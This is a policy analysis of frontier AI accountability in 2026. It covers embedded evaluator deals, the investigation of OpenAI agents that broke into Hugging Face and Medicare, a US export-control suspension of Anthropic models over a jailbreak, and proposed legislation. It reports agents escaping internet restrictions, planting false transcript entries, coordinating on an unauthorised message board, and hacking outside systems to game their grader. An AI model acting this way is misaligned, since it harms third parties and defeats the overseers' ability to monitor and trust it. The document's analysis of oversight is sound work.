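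Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence".

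The proposed terms were less generous to evaluators at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first announced partner was Faculty, the AI business of consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* adds that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work but thought governments or a shared fund should eventually provide the money.

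The same day, more than 100 researchers published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant business with a frontier developer. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture appears not to meet this standard.

METR is a better choice for independence because it says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's right to publish makes these ties less worrying, since other experts can examine its reasoning.

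Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share sufficiently important details after an internal review. METR's embedded staff keep their work separate from colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

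Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. Anthropic's newer evaluators have fewer rights, and those at the lowest of its three levels need its approval to publish.

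OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. Several of the agreements concern alignment, how far a model does what its developers intend.

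| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model design |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; contact mainly with approved staff |
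| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | One run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of these terms. Apollo's rules on staff interviews are among the most restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, for example in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because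 a finding is unfavourable.

These rules give OpenAI some protection against rumours, and Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces the harm. But the rules also make it difficult to use interviews to learn things that nobody wrote down, which is the best use of them.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

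Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from the companies' and evaluators' own announcements.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, because evaluators can talk mainly to approved employees, for a few weeks or months, which is less access than an employee would normally have. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. The assessments may still find serious problems. OpenAI plans to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, including information on how test results affect releases.

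METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to the original promise. It also resembles AAL-2, because METR can examine the company's practices instead of relying only on the tests Anthropic chooses to show it. It is too early to know whether METR will use its right to criticise Anthropic, or how often Anthropic will demand cuts.

### Access that a company can withdraw

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Chiodo expects evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees to find it hard to criticise people they have befriended, and bank examiners face the same difficulty. But a bank cannot legally remove its examiners because it dislikes their questions, whereas an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, or let it expire and offer the next evaluator less.

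Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators say. An evaluator that needs access to the next model may soften a criticism without anyone asking it to. Outsiders could not detect this, even if the contract guaranteed the right to publish.

A company can also restrict access by making its own staff afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't show why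 OpenAI dismissed them, but employees who believe Balesni will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Supporters of voluntary access can answer that withdrawing it would hurt a company's reputation. If Anthropic ended METR's access after an unfavourable report, journalists and legislators would notice, and customers might ask what the company was hiding. Evaluators can also withhold their endorsement. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

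This answer works best against a sudden expulsion. It works less well if a company gradually narrows the scope, delays a transcript or approves fewer interviews, because these steps are unlikely to attract press coverage. Publishing the access agreement would help, since outsiders could compare each new version with the last. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Kembery and Reed's proposal would add published conditions for revoking access, so a company that ended an evaluation early would have to say which condition applied.

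None of these measures would force a company to keep admitting evaluators. Amodei defends voluntary evaluation on the grounds that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should set standards in parallel with legislation. This is a good reason to start without a law, and METR could begin work at Anthropic within about a month of his essay. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation alongside the company's voluntary measures. A law could give evaluators the right to enter a company and question its staff in private, and could penalise companies that obstruct them. Until such a law exists, companies can refuse to let evaluators in, including those with the most to hide.

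## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and its outside investigation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an attack by its AI agents, although no law required it to. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The others apparently ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to customers, that had some of its usual safeguards switched off.

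### How OpenAI found out

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchange messages with other agents and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a hacking test; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents' activity disables an internal service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, replaces it and restarts the tests |
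| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

On 17 July OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The alert two days later concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigating the alert compared findings with Hugging Face and learned that one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account had appeared in both companies' investigations. KQED reported that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

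OpenAI acted quickly once it suspected its agents, but its conduct in the preceding weeks is harder to defend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that agents escaped again, undetected, two days after staff had cleaned up the first compromised system. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of handling incidents had not understood the importance of the agents' messages to one another.

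### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they agreed terms on 29 July and planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

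OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but could not search the company's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn from its own researchers.

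The two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part and what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also considered whether the test's design had contributed. No question concerned whether OpenAI's staff had responded properly. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's systems. In Bovens's terms, the actor had decided which questions the forum could ask.

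OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 word-for-word passages of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. It also cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

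The outside investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they were unusually frank in admitting that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which criticisms they softened.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. Until the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They traced a sample of messages about the attack and found that the set had no transcripts from most of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, and assembled a larger one. The investigators think the final set covers slightly more than 90% of what agents did on the message board during the main week. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it could have refused, and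 the investigators would have had to publish a report based on less than a third of the activity.

### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Judging by the transcripts, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was graded, although early accounts suggested that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce passing answers, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

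The test's design encouraged the agents to cheat. An estimated 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents assigned those targets looked for another way to pass. Companies that run similar tests can use this finding to remove impossible tasks.

The investigators consider serious tampering with the records unlikely but cannot rule it out. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that agents had planted. The entries they found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no sign that agents had successfully altered transcripts afterward. But by 19 July agents probably had enough control over OpenAI's systems to edit the message board, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July.

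The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Another company's model might have been safer to use, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

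### Records and weights as evidence

Almost everything the public knows about the break-in comes from records. The two companies' security records showed who the attacker was, OpenAI's alerts showed what its staff had overlooked, and the transcripts showed the agents' motives. Nobody could have learned any of this from model weights. A rule requiring developers to publish the models they release would also not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

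Access to the model would still have helped answer other questions. The investigators could have replaced the impossible tasks with possible ones and checked whether the agents still attacked outsiders. They could also have tested whether the agents would do something worse under other conditions, a subject the agreement excluded. Private access would have been enough for these experiments.

The transcripts were reliable evidence partly because the agents could not easily change them. Agents edited some logs they could open, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a separate method. A law that requires developers to record what their agents do should therefore also require them to keep the records out of the agents' reach.

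### The Medicare case

On 18 June, before they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the access. It admitted the access publicly in October.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected itself to the attack. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. By contrast, OpenAI had more control over the timing of disclosure in the Medicare case. METR's investigation was no safeguard here, because the access took place eight days before the period OpenAI let METR examine.

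Some delay may have been reasonable, since a company needs time to work out what its agents did. But a first warning does not require a full explanation, and an early warning would have helped the Australian government look for damage.

### Which reports the law required

California's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the attack might count as deceiving the developer, but doubted that it met the law's test of increased catastrophic risk.

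Arnold and Llerena wrote before outsiders knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August investigation found that agents had falsified records to fool an automated grader, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. SB 53 does not specify whether fooling a developer's grader counts as deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may need a full investigation to learn whether it must report an incident, although reports are supposed to help officials decide what to investigate.

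The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. SB 53 probably did not require a report on the Medicare access either, unless the access injured someone or met the test for deception. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to give notice, so it helps little when only the intruder's developer knows about the intrusion.

The EU has a wider reporting duty. If the Hugging Face break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, and if the rules cover models under test, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting it was 25 July. On the same assumptions, and if the duty extends to the Medicare incident in Australia, a report on that incident was due by 5 September at the latest, which was before OpenAI notified the Australian government.

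Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met these deadlines. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported to the Commission, its agents hijacked a German wiki in May. The Commission would not say when it received that report, according to Fortune (2026). The public learned of OpenAI's connection to the incident from Reuters in September, according to Mission Local.

### Pauses, inquiries and a lawsuit

By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Four days later it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. The company apparently did not know about every model its systems were running.

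The next pause, in August, affected models that OpenAI meant to sell. The company suspended their reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and operation with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

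OpenAI lost time to these pauses, so they were more than symbolic. But OpenAI decided what to pause and when it was safe to resume, and the September incident came only 23 days after it had restarted its largest run.

Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer their questions, according to Fortune. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

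The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, though people often connect the two. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. Unlike the METR investigators, a court can order the company to produce records from May and June and make its staff testify about them.

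### Did voluntary disclosure work?

OpenAI's supporters can point to a good deal of evidence in its favour. The company disclosed the incident within a day of making the connection and let investigators read unredacted transcripts. It also published embarrassing facts, including its decision in June to let the test continue. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations, and the public would know far less about the agents' behaviour without it. Heavy penalties for every incident might also discourage companies from looking for them.

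Critics answer that the disclosure came too late and on OpenAI's terms. The agents had been misbehaving since May, and Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI's report gives many of the dates. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication, and they were not allowed to check whether OpenAI's staff had responded adequately.

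The critics have the stronger case, mainly because of Medicare. OpenAI was quick and fairly open when the victim had already gone public, but much slower when it had more control over the timing. A voluntary system is least reliable in cases like this, where only the company knows something has happened.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that protecting OpenAI's valuable secrets need not prevent deeper investigations. Outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, she says, and the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI's agreement with METR had ruled out examining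 how training had produced the behaviour, a central question for such an investigation.

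## Executive orders, a suspension and a voluntary accord in the United States

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The department used export controls because Congress had passed no law for frontier models. That year the Trump administration also issued an executive order seeking early access to powerful models and persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord.

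### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The government was already testing some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this by agreement with developers, much as AISI does in Britain. The consulting firm EY dates the latest agreements to 5 May 2026, and the newsletter Superintelligence names the companies as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

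President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a system with three parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
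- The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers choose whether to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Trump nearly issued the order in May, but the White House withdrew it over fears that it would hold back innovation. The final version cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

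The order doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Keeping the test classified stops developers from preparing a model for it, but outsiders cannot check whether the NSA sets the threshold sensibly or applies it equally to rival companies. TechTarget (2026) also doubts that early access will be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts.

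### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic gave the government a preview before the release and worked with it to reduce the risks.

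At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were already unavailable when *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the news shortly after midnight.

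Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, gave a very different account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

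Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Amazon researchers had found the method. How the government heard about it is less certain. InfoQ (2026) relays reports that Amazon's security team alerted the White House, and Slaughter and May mention a report that Amazon's contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

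The available evidence suggests the danger was smaller than Sacks claimed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted to redeploy the model, so its tests need independent support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* provides a little by quoting a cybersecurity researcher who had seen the findings and thought they showed only the questions that "normal defenders would ask".

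### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the government uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The government had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein believes this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

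Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries. It did not explain what military intelligence use the models had. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

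It is harder to determine whether a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Anthropic's customers get answers from its models without receiving the weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

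The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. In response, the Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

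Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and this could include a model's answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the models themselves, whether or not their answers were dangerous. To justify the whole ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

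The export rules were also a poor match for the stated danger. The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. It kept foreign employees away from the model, though Anthropic might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with officials and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to keep the models off the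 market for so long.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic continued to consult the government about which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence after the formal order ended.

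Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic announced them on the day it got its models back. In a post reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any intention to require approval.

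Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe the White House pressure only as reported, and add that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the Anthropic suspension, for which the letter is public. It is unclear what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

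### The White House accord

The administration turned to persuasion again in September, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

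The one-page accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

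Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might bring a case against a company that falsely told the public it had kept its promises, but a company could openly drop them without breaking any law.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies are supposed to develop standards together, which might later become law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the same day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

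Under Bovens's definition, the board committee would be the forum that judges the company. Directors can have real power, including over whether to dismiss a chief executive. But they have a duty to shareholders, who may lose money from a delayed release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors would be judging someone who can replace them.

Trump soon created a group to lead the government's work on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names its members as Clayton, who is the director of national intelligence, Vance and Bessent. Officials met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) takes from a White House statement:

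| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold the board committee's first compliance review |

These dates improve on the original page. Under them, auditors would start a year before Illinois's first compulsory audits, though without Illinois's publication rule or fines. Nine weeks after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable, but it was too early to know whether any company would keep to it.

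### Regulation by presidential discretion

The June suspension shows that the government can stop a closed model within hours. That speed would be valuable if criminals were using a model to attack hospitals. In contrast, by early December the European Commission had not opened a formal case over incidents that became public in July.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman criticise this way of governing in *Presidential Regulation* (2025), written before these events. They argue that presidents increasingly regulate the economy with their own powers instead of waiting for Congress or agencies to make rules. Political deadlock encourages this, and courts tend to defer to a president on national security. They call the result "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary administrative law.

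Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the criticism to Anthropic and OpenAI. Strictly, the Commerce Department sent the June letter under powers that Congress had given it, so the suspension is not a pure example of a president acting alone. Still, it fits the description well:

- **Transparency:** the public learned the legal basis from a leak, and the government's reasons largely from a former adviser.
- **Accountability:** a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later. Executive Order 14409 also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.
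- **Stability:** in May 2025 the administration scrapped a rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. Thirteen months later it used export law to control access to models.

Discretion also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting the effort in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the suspension, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, but a published standard would have let either side show whether the company had met the same test as its competitors.

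The suspension may also discourage the cooperation the administration wants. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and still lost access to its market three days after launch. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warns that AI companies will now have to keep "looking over their shoulder" for creative uses of old laws. A company that finds a fault in a partner's model may hesitate to report it if the likely result is a worldwide shutdown.

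Defenders of executive action can fairly argue that Congress had given the executive branch no better option. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The European Commission's power to order temporary measures suggests that such a process need not be slow. Bills before the US Congress would create a comparable power.

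Any such power is much stronger over a closed model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived. American export rules also exempt software that is widely available to the public. The digital rights group EFF fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and now argues that restricting AI models raises the same free speech concerns.

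For people outside the United States, the suspension is a serious argument for open weights. A hospital in Portugal that used Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a letter it could not read or challenge, while a hospital running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Slaughter and May advise companies that depend on a single American provider to prepare for another suspension.

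## The FRONTIER Act and the rival proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the US government stretched its export rules to stop a model because no law gave it a more direct way to do so. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would provide one. It would also set national rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and override California, New York and Illinois rules on the same subjects. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

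The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two representatives published on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The sponsors then narrowed its preemption of state laws and rewrote the rules on audits.

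### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a company more duties as it grows, based on its revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
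| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Have a licensed verifier assess whether its safety plans are adequate |

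California's test is based only on revenue, which must exceed $500 million a year. The federal test also includes spending, but a company must pass both parts. It would therefore catch a company that spends heavily before it has many customers only if that company also passed the revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework.

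A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds every two years and could raise but never lower them. Allowing only increases makes sense for the financial thresholds, which inflation erodes, but it is a mistake for the computation threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro already falls far below 10²⁶ operations. If methods keep improving, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

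### Stronger and weaker than the state laws

The bill's most important addition is a set of minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write them and would review them every year. Under California's SB 53, a company must address ten subjects but largely decides what to promise. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could require, for example, that every company test its models with web search on if its customers have it. An auditor would then check each year whether the company followed a framework that had to meet the federal requirements.

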